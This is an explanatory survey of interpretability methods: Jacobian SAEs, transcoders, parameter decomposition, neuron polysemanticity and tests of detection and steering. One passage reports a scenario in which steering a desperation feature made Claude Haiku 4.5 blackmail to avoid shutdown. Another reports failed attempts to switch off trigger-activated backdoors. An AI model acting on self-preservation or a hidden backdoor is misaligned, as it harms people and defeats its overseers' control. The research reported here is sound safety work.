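Each feature depends on both coordinates, which makes four connections. The singular vectors give the new coordinates p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2. Then f₁ = 4.24p and f₂ = 1.41q, so only two connections remain. The coefficients 4.24 and 1.41 are the singular values. The Local Interaction Basis multiplies each coordinate by its singular value, so that coordinates with more influence on the next layer become larger. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards, because each layer's axes depend on the features chosen for the layer after it.

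The Local Interaction Basis worked best on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Across the five models, PCA kept a total of about 14 directions in the middle layer that appeared irrelevant to later computation, while the Local Interaction Basis kept only 3. The Local Interaction Basis also needed fewer connections than PCA through the attention layer in every model, but through the MLP layer in only three. Its directions weren't clearly easier to interpret.

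The results were more consistent on networks with two hidden layers trained to classify small photographs. In each layer, the method isolated one direction that separated animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spread over several directions. When the researchers set the value along this direction to its average for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement was expected because the intervention supplied part of the answer, but the increase confirms that the network used the direction for this distinction.

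In GPT-2 small, 80–95% of the connections could be removed without raising the loss by more than 0.1, with either PCA or the Local Interaction Basis. The latter allowed slightly more removals, but the difference was noisy. The first four directions encoded the token's position in the text. Most others were hard to interpret, and the remaining connections were too dense to follow by hand.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. In the earlier pentagon example, no two axes could separate the five features, however accurately the Jacobian measured their effects. Saturation seems a less likely explanation, because averaging gradients along a path from a baseline gave similar results.

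Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, pursue a similar aim without that assumption. They train one SAE on an MLP layer's input x and another on its output y, minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

Here k is the number of active latents in each SAE, and J_ij is the rate at which output latent i changes with input latent j. The last term encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents.

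This is close to penalising attributions between latents, which an earlier researcher had abandoned partly because it took too much computation. Farnik and colleagues made it practical by using TopK SAEs. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian for one token has about a billion entries, but if only 32 latents are active on each side, only 1,024 entries need to be computed. They also derived a fast formula for those entries. Training both SAEs took about twice as long as training a single ordinary one.

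On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, this made the Jacobian much sparser, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and the latents were about as interpretable. The Jacobians were also much sparser for trained models than for models with random weights, so the sparsity seems to reflect something the models learned. Heap and colleagues had found that explanation scores for ordinary SAEs were often too similar to tell the two apart.

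However, each pair of SAEs covers only one MLP layer, and connections can be sparse without being important to the final output. The Jacobian also leaves out latents that TopK has not selected, and Li's experiments showed that these latents can account for much of the change after an intervention.

### Transcoders

Jacobian SAEs describe what happens between a layer's input and output, but they leave the original MLP in place. A transcoder replaces it with a wider layer that has only a few active latents on each input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs to minimise

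‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where T(x) is the transcoder's output. It has the same two stages as an SAE, but it uses the layer's input to predict the layer's output. In the three-neuron layer that computes x², a transcoder would only have to reproduce x². It could ignore the pattern of neuron activations inside the layer, which misled PCA.

The main advantage is that connections between transcoder latents don't depend on the input. Each latent has an encoder vector e, which it uses to read the residual stream, and a decoder vector d, which it writes to the stream. If we ignore normalisation, the direct contribution of latent i to a later latent j on the same token is

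zᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

Only zᵢ changes between inputs. The dot product comes from the transcoders' weights, so a researcher can calculate it once and use it for any text. With SAEs on either side of an ordinary MLP, the connection also depends on how the MLP's neurons respond to the input.

The encoder vectors can also reveal a latent's meaning without any example text. For one latent in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues compared its encoder vector with the embedding of every token. The best matches included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to Eastern European surnames.

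Dunefsky et al. trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as SAEs with similar sparsity. In a blind comparison on the smaller Pythia model, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents. Among the interpretable latents, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. The difference between 41 and 38 is small enough to be chance, but transcoder latents don't appear to be less interpretable than SAE latents.

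A transcoder can imitate a layer's outputs without using the same parts as the layer. If an MLP copied its input, for example, the transcoder's objective would be the same as an SAE's, so it would equally favor compound latents such as "red square". The squared error also gives the most weight to large outputs, even if later layers don't use them.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, raise a similar objection. Like an SAE, a transcoder can split broad latents into narrower ones as its dictionary grows, and in the extreme case it would memorise the training data instead of finding the model's general rules. They also point out that a transcoder computes its outputs differently from the original layer, which makes it hard to relate its latents to the model's own weights or to predict what it will do on unfamiliar data.

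### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this mismatch by splitting up the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It writes the list of all the network's weights, θ, as a sum of components:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network. Each input should need only a few components, and each component should be simple. Training encourages simplicity by penalising the rank of a component's matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent input directions that affect its output.

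APD uses attributions to choose which components to use for each input. For a single output y, the simplest attribution for component c is the dot product of P_c with the gradient of y with respect to the weights. This estimates how much y would fall without the component. APD combines these estimates over all the network's outputs, keeps the components with the highest attributions, and runs the network again with only those. Training then adjusts these components to reproduce the original output.

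For example, suppose y = 3x₁ + 2x₂, so the weights are (3, 2). On the input (1, 0), y is 3 and its gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 0). Here are two ways to split the weights if only one component can stay active:

| Components | Attributions | Output with one component |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 2) | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both pairs add up to the original weights, but only the first can reproduce the output with one component. Training therefore favours components that do separate jobs.

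In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey explains that each training step takes two forward and two backward passes. The first pair calculates the attributions used to choose components, and the second trains those components. These components should then get higher attributions on similar inputs, so training tends to reinforce the initial choice. A poor gradient estimate can select the wrong components, for instance when saturation makes an important component's attribution too small.

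The 2025 experiments covered only toy models whose mechanisms were known in advance. One had to compute more functions than it had neurons, and another spread its functions over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms with small errors, but it was hard to apply to larger networks because it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to training settings.

In May 2026, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied a newer method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another. This takes much less memory than splitting all the weights at once. A correction term ensures that the subcomponents add up exactly to the original weights.

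VPD also no longer relies on gradient attributions. Like an intermediate method before it, it trains a second network to predict each subcomponent's causal importance on each token, from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 should be wholly or partly removable without changing the output, while one with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength.

VPD differs from that intermediate method mainly by testing these predictions more strictly. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removed them together would make them look unimportant. VPD therefore removes different combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, by varying amounts. It chooses some of these removals at random and searches for others that damage the output most.

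This test also discourages a decomposition from splitting a general mechanism into many narrow copies and marking only one as important on each input. The random test would often leave several other copies switched on as well, making the combined effect too large.

Braun and colleagues split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 were active on each token. The model's loss, without the correction term, depended on which ones they kept:

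| Weights used | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |

The third column shows that the active subcomponents alone miss much of what the model learned in training, although the decomposition looks quite accurate in the second. Few papers report the measure in the third column, so it is hard to compare VPD with other methods. The only other figure Braun and colleagues know of is 10%, for an SAE with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

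VPD didn't use more subcomponents when it was given up to eight times as many, whereas larger transcoders did split their latents. This is good evidence that VPD avoids splitting, one of the main problems with activation dictionaries. VPD also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders with similar sparsity, but that comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the final output. VPD had no consistent lead over transcoders trained on the same objectives, though its results depended less on which objective the researchers used for testing. When the researchers ignored subcomponents with an importance below 0.1, an AI judge found the rest about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

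The subcomponents are parts of the real weights, so they can be edited directly. Braun and colleagues did this to change how the model predicts emoticons. They also found that subcomponents in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, which would be hard to find by studying one head at a time.

The decomposition was much less reliable when a search looked for harmful combinations of subcomponents to remove. Removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents produced a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every possible attack. Even so, a low importance value shows only that a subcomponent can be removed in most combinations.

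## How the target changes the verdict on single neurons

Much of the work on decomposition starts from the judgement that neurons are too polysemantic to study one at a time. Researchers reached that judgement from activations, by looking for a common theme in the inputs that made a neuron fire most strongly. Cammarata recalls two poor results from 2023. The median neuron that Bricken and colleagues rated scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

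In October and November 2026, three publications argued that most neurons are readable after all. They used newer models and better tools, but they also widened the target from what makes a neuron fire to include what it adds to the output and how the rest of the network uses it.

### A neuron for "John"

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, but an automated description of when it fires, the kind much earlier work relied on, doesn't mention that word. The neuron therefore seems to combine two unrelated subjects when judged by its activations, even though its effect is the same on both prompts.

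To see how one reads a neuron's effect, we need a little more detail than the ReLU neurons in earlier examples provide. In Llama and many other current models, each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate a and a second value b, and its activation is

h = SiLU(a) × b

The neuron then adds hw to the stream, where w is its fixed output vector. When a is well above zero, SiLU(a) is close to a and the gate is open. When a is well below zero, SiLU(a) is close to zero and the gate is nearly closed. For example, h is −11.8 when a = 4 and b = −3, but only −0.2 when a = −4 and b = 3.

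A strong activation can therefore have either sign, and the neuron adds opposite vectors depending on the sign. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, and interpreting w itself would get the direction backwards. Shone and Dunlap described output vectors in words using the J-lens, whose directions come from averaged gradients. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

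Knowing the effect also suggests a better description of the inputs, namely that the neuron fires where "John" is about to be useful. Cammarata found something similar with a Titanic neuron. Some of its firings seemed unrelated to the ship, but the next word was often "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the text before each firing. So at least some apparent polysemanticity comes from describing a neuron by the preceding text and ignoring what the model is about to output.

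Whether "John" counts as one job still depends on how the neuron will be used. It is a single, well-defined part for someone who wants to stop the model from writing "John", but it would cause false alarms in a monitor for password cracking because it also activates on text about the Bible.

Conversely, units that activate on similar examples can have different effects. Anthropic found several learned features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, all with similar activating examples. In a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, strengthening one of these features made the model blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. That feature fed into later features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it. These were dictionary features, not neurons, but the same problem applies to anything labelled by its strongest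 activating examples.

### "At once" and "ever"

Shone and Dunlap's main result on polysemanticity is that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

Bricken and colleagues had given a reason to expect neurons that add two things at once, even in a network without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that stands for "A or B" and raises both tokens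 whenever it fires. Bricken and colleagues also trained real models with very sparse activations and still got polysemantic neurons. The 1% figure suggests that neurons in current language models rarely work this way, perhaps because thousands of others are available to tell A from B.

A neuron that never adds two concepts at once may still add different concepts at different times. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 sampled occasions. On 700 of them its activation is positive and it adds "Paris", and on the other 300 its activation is negative and it adds something to do with enzymes. It never adds both together, so it contributes nothing to the 1%, but its label would need two entries. The 1% is also a share of cases, not of neurons, so a neuron that rarely did two things at once would hardly affect it.

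When explaining a single output, the relevant question is whether a neuron plays several roles at once, on the same input. Its roles on other inputs rarely matter once we know the input and the sign of the activation. They matter more in a catalogue of neurons that someone will later search for dangerous behaviour, because the catalogue needs to cover everything a neuron ever does.

Shone and Dunlap answer two other objections to analyzing individual neurons. The first is that neurons in different layers may be hard to compare, because earlier work suggested that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The second objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. They confirmed that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those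 neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst can interpret them individually, though there are many to interpret.

### Sorting firings by cause and use

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked at neurons from both sides. The team, which includes Cammarata, works at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

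For a given neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drove its firings and which later neurons used its output. They then group firings with similar causes and uses into modes. A neuron whose firings all have the same causes and the same uses has one mode, however varied the texts look to a reader. The "John" neuron shows how this differs from the other two counts:

| What is counted | Count for the "John" neuron |
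|---|---|
| Subjects that make it fire | 2 |
| Words it adds | 1 |
| Modes | 1 or 2 |

The last entry depends on how finely one groups the causes. Different earlier neurons presumably recognise password tools and Gospels, so a strict grouping would separate those firings. A looser one would merge them because "John" goes to the same place in both cases. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one calls a single concept.

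Most of the neurons studied had either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal importance than the rest. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Weighting modes by importance makes sense if the aim is to describe how the model normally works. It is less reassuring to an auditor, who may be looking for rare behaviour.

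To write labels, Tigges and colleagues used AI research agents, which ran experiments on each neuron and summarised its behaviour in words. They then checked how much someone could do with the description alone:

- A judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, token by token, undid 73% of the damage from ablating it. The 73% is relative to the most that any simulation could have restored.
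- A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. A vague description such as "places in the American West" would do nearly as well as an exact one. Colin and colleagues' first experiment on image networks had the same weakness. Passages about Utah would make a better comparison than random text.

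The simulation is a much more demanding test because it needs the right strength at the right token and is scored by its effect on the model. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and a simulation could restore at most 0.08, a score of 73% would mean restoring about 0.058. The 73% score is the best evidence in the dispute that short descriptions capture something the model uses, but it covers only strong activations and leaves about a quarter of the recoverable effect unexplained.

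### The 90% estimate

Cammarata's essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B in which about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Counting poles makes sense because the two signs add opposite vectors, but it gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If the two poles were independent, both would have a single main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. The difference may be smaller, since some neurons, like the one for "John", fire strongly with only one sign.

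Cammarata is open about how much the figure depends on choices made along the way, including what counts as "one thing" and how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts. The Titanic neuron's weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose its strongest activation is 10, and its activations fall into these ranges:

| Subject | Activation |
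|---|---|
| The Titanic | 6 to 10 |
| Other voyages | 3 to 6 |
| Steam engines | 1 to 3 |

For the same neuron, a cut-off at 60% of the maximum leaves one subject, 30% leaves two, and 10% leaves three. Counting the three subjects as three separate jobs is a further choice, since someone could describe them all as "steamship-era travel".

Percentile cut-offs cause a different problem. Suppose a neuron responds to the Titanic, which comes up on one token in 10,000. The top 3% of the neuron's activations covers 300 of those tokens, at most one of which is about the Titanic. A sample drawn evenly from that range would make this very specific neuron seem to respond to many unrelated things. A neuron for a common subject, such as dates, would look much more specific under the same rule. Cammarata notes that percentiles are more common but prefers to rely on each neuron's own range of activations,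 and is somewhat against imposing one standard on all neurons.

When Cammarata looked more closely at smaller sets of neurons and considered only strong activations, the share that weren't arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%. This higher figure measures something different, because it uses a stricter activation cut-off and a looser criterion that a neuron with two related functions can pass.

It makes sense to concentrate on strong activations because they seem to account for most of a neuron's effect. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Measuring effects can therefore justify a cut-off that would look arbitrary from the activations alone.

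*do we need sparsity afterall*, a small study of Gemma 2 2B that took about 20 hours, selected neurons with a large effect, measured as activation times gradient, and compared their activations across prompts. These neurons often had stable roles, such as tracking an entity, that were not visible in the population as a whole. The study is preliminary, but it illustrates how the share of readable neurons can rise just because the sample leaves out those with little effect.

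### A smaller share and a larger number

Tigges and colleagues also measured how many neurons the model needs for each token. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

A small rise in loss can represent a large loss of ability. In Braun and colleagues' work on splitting weights, a 4.8% rise returned a small language model to where it had been after 27% of its training compute. That conversion from loss to compute doesn't carry over to a different model, but it is a reason not to dismiss a rise of 2.9%.

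inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the sparsity figures all came from one model. Its study took the 2.9% rise as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons other models must keep on each token to stay within it. The 23 open models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLPs, and six were mixtures of experts.

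In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
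| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The two trends are compatible with each other and with the claim that most neurons have one function. Even if all 286,000 neurons had clear labels, a complete account of how the model predicts one token would have 286,000 entries, too many to be useful to a human reader. Larger models may well be clean in the sense that their parts are readable, but they are getting worse if "clean" means that the explanation is short.

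inneratom-ai also disputes the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and the original test left it untouched. Counting its neurons as kept raises the share to about 18%. That fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that the shared expert could lose neurons too, the model needed 12%. So 7.8%, 12% and 18% can all be correct descriptions of one model. The 12% seems the fairest for comparison with dense models, because it counts every neuron and lets any of them go.

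Both studies rank neurons by activation strength, which makes their neuron counts higher than necessary. In the four-unit network from earlier, the activations on input A were (8, 0.5, 0, 4). Keeping the two most active units, 1 and 4, lowers the output from 6 to 1, while keeping the two with the largest effects, 2 and 4, leaves it at 6. A ranking by raw activation also depends on each neuron's arbitrary scale. The 286,000 neurons are therefore sufficient, but ranking by effect could reduce the number needed.

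The number of neurons needed would probably be much smaller for a narrow question. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, but they only had to account for the difference between two logits. The larger counts come from preserving the whole prediction on ordinary text, so they don't contradict this result.

inneratom-ai's most interesting objection concerns the router. Neurons inside experts looked unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. If a router sent an expert nothing but French, any neuron in it would look like a neuron for French. To test this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons then looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore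 comes from sorting the tokens first.

This matters a lot for the claim that neurons are selective in themselves, but less for explaining the model as it normally runs, since the neuron then receives only the tokens routed to its expert. The objection may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its choice of expert depends much less on the token. inneratom-ai had not yet run the check on that model.

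### Which texts the neurons were shown

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), who admired the Goodfire work, asked which prompts and documents it had used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems that nobody has seen yet, and ordinary text may contain no examples of them. The post suggests a simple standard: an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. It also lists five kinds of text on which to test the results:

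- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated system with hidden states
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens and other sequences that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts, constitutions and other documents that developers emphasise in later training
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

None of this shows that the neuron results would fail on such texts, but the choice of text affects every way of counting. A list of subjects can include only those that appear in the sample, and Shone and Dunlap's 1% is a share of sampled cases. Their readings of effects also depend on the text, because the J-lens is an average over passages, and Elie points out that a different collection gives a different lens. The modes found depend on the sample too. One with too little text about weather would have missed the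 Colorado neuron's tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues' third test gives a partial answer. Text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens shows that the neuron's description holds beyond the corpus. But the agent writes that text from the description, so the test can't find triggers that the description leaves out. Finding those would require running the neuron on the five kinds of text above and looking for strong activations that the description doesn't predict.

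Bricken and colleagues set similar criteria for a useful decomposition in 2023. These included being able to describe what activates each part in a way that makes sense on a diverse dataset, potentially with artificial or unusual examples. They also wanted each part's downstream effects to be consistent with that description. The "John" neuron's effects are consistent with its description only after someone has used those effects to rewrite it.

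### Is there a real disagreement about superposition?

Much of the dispute is about whether to count the inputs a neuron fires on or the effects it has on the output. Both sides agree that the "John" neuron fires on two subjects and adds one word. The argument over superposition is different because it concerns why inputs share a neuron, and the two explanations lead to different predictions.

Under superposition, a network with too few neurons puts unrelated features in the same neuron because they rarely occur at the same time. Cammarata proposes instead that neurons start by detecting one thing and then extend to related things, which the essay calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

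With enough intermediate steps, a person could connect almost any two things this way, so a plausible chain constructed afterwards is weak evidence. Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from watching neurons grow during training. The history of the "iy" neuron makes its mixture less arbitrary, which should help in guessing what else might trigger it, but the neuron still responds to all three, and someone using it as a detector has to deal with that.

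Cammarata also revisits the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces and jets of flame also activate it, and round things push its activation in the opposite direction. This reinterpretation gives a better account of what the neuron detects, partly by considering negative as well as positive activations, and doesn't involve effects on the output. It is also easy to test, since V shapes without cats or cars should activate the neuron and round-faced cats should not.

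The same report describes a more direct test of superposition. Cammarata cut a layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixtures, those 10 should have been hard to interpret. Instead, each had a clear but broader meaning. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had detected curves at different angles.

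The layer behind this striking result may have been an easy case. Bricken and colleagues expect superposition when features are sparse, but curves appear in nearly every photograph. A language model must represent vast numbers of rare names and facts, and packing unrelated ones into the same neurons would cause much less interference. The equivalent experiment on a language model would be more informative.

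Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical model but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. Linsefors also cites Braun and colleagues' decomposition of weights, which found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there are MLP neurons. If each neuron did many unrelated jobs, one would expect more subcomponents. This last argument rests on one small model and an imperfect decomposition.

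*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the principal components of the activations gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata's own results suggest that this may be partly because AlexNet is an older network. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to interpret when researchers first studied it, but 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

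If Linsefors is right, readable neurons would remove the need to decompose MLP layers but not the residual stream. One could describe the stream as a sum of what neurons have added, and Shone and Dunlap treat each neuron as a vector that the context switches on. But attention layers also add to the stream, and a list of neurons doesn't explain what those layers contribute.

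## Testing whether the decomposition kept what was needed

A clear label doesn't guarantee that a neuron or latent is useful for a particular job. The four-unit network from earlier shows why each job needs its own test. Its output is y = 10h₂ + 5h₃ + min(h₄, 1), and unit 1 fires on inputs A and C but not on B and D.

| Unit | Separates A and C from B and D? | Change in y on A when raised by 1 | Change in y on A when set to zero |
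|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfectly | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | No | +10 | −5 |
| 3 | No | +5 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 0 | −1 |

Unit 1 is a perfect detector but has no effect on the output. Unit 3 could raise the output on A but did not help produce it. Unit 4 helped produce that output but could not raise it further.

### Detection against cheap alternatives

To test a detector, a researcher labels some texts, chooses a latent using part of them, and measures how well it classifies the rest. Holding out texts matters more as dictionaries grow. If 16,384 latents each fired at random on half of all texts, about 16 of them would match every label in a set of ten texts by chance (16,384 / 2¹⁰ = 16).

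The score should then be compared with that of a keyword search. If the search does just as well, there is no reason to examine the network's internals. The held-out texts should therefore include harmful requests that avoid the obvious words, and harmless ones that contain them, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A linear probe trained on the same labelled examples provides the upper reference point.

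Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open-weight models without any labels. The choice was based on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, its automated description and its J-lens words. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most attractive when no labelled examples are available yet.

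Even a detector with a good score can raise mostly false alarms in use, because harmful messages are rare. For example, a detector might catch 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If 100 messages in 100,000 are harmful, it catches 90 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are right.

Good detection is also weak evidence of what the model will do with the information. For models that take images or video as well as text, *Say What You Know* (2026) compares the models' own answers with probes on their internal activations, using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The probes did better on all eight tasks. For crimes in surveillance video, the AUC was 89.9% for the probe and 77.1% for the model's answers. Some of that gap may come from the probes' training, which could teach them the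 labellers' criteria. But the activations evidently held information that the answers did not fully use.

The mismatch can be dangerous when people check only the output. Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous material, but the model's accuracy on questions about that material can fall while the knowledge remains. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

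### Steering at matched strength

Almost any direction will change a model's output if the activations are pushed far enough along it, so a fair comparison of two directions has to match the strength of the pushes. One way is to give every push the same length, relative to the typical length of the activation vector. Another is to strengthen each push until it degrades the model's writing by the same amount, then compare how much of the wanted effect each produces. The second is closer to what a user cares about, but it depends on a good measure of degradation.

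The *Neuron Persona Library* mixes the two. It pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" The first push was 1.25 times as long as the typical vector in the residual stream. If the reply was incoherent, the library retried at 1, 0.75 and 0.5 times that vector's length, and kept the coherent reply from the strongest push. In about 4% of the kept replies, the model said it was something other than an AI. For example, pushing one neuron in layer 7 made it say it was a smallpox virus. Because the kept replies come from pushes of different strengths, they are better for finding interesting neurons than for ranking them.

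Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to its purpose. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, with latents could lower its overall performance on benchmarks. Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so tests for side effects should include some free writing by the model.

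In their main experiment, they tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to catch such models, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A probe learns a direction for detecting a behaviour, which need not be a good direction for controlling it. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user looking for a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

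By contrast, the output vectors of Shone and Dunlap's neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, although the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detection.

### Latents that respond and latents that act

The most direct evidence that detection and control come apart inside a dictionary comes from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. For each latent, they applied the logit lens to its direction and listed the top 20 tokens. They then computed two scores from that list:

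- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that also appear on the list.
- The output score measures how far a push along the latent makes the model produce a token from the list.

To get the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent's code by ten times the largest code on that prompt. They took the token from the list that now ranked highest, and computed

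P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where p is that token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P after the push minus P before it. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a token ranked 1,000th still has a first factor of 0.996. In practice the score is nearly the same as the token's probability.

A latent in layer 8 of one model fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of only 0.000005. Pushing this latent moderately had no useful effect, and pushing it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though it had just read "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was pushed at the right strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

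Few latents scored highly on both measures. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and latents in the layers in between scored low on both. The few that scored highly on both tended to promote words that often follow their main token. Strengthening a latent for "contact", for example, made the model write "lenses". Such a latent seems to act partly as if its word had just appeared in the text, which is not the effect someone wants when steering towards that word.

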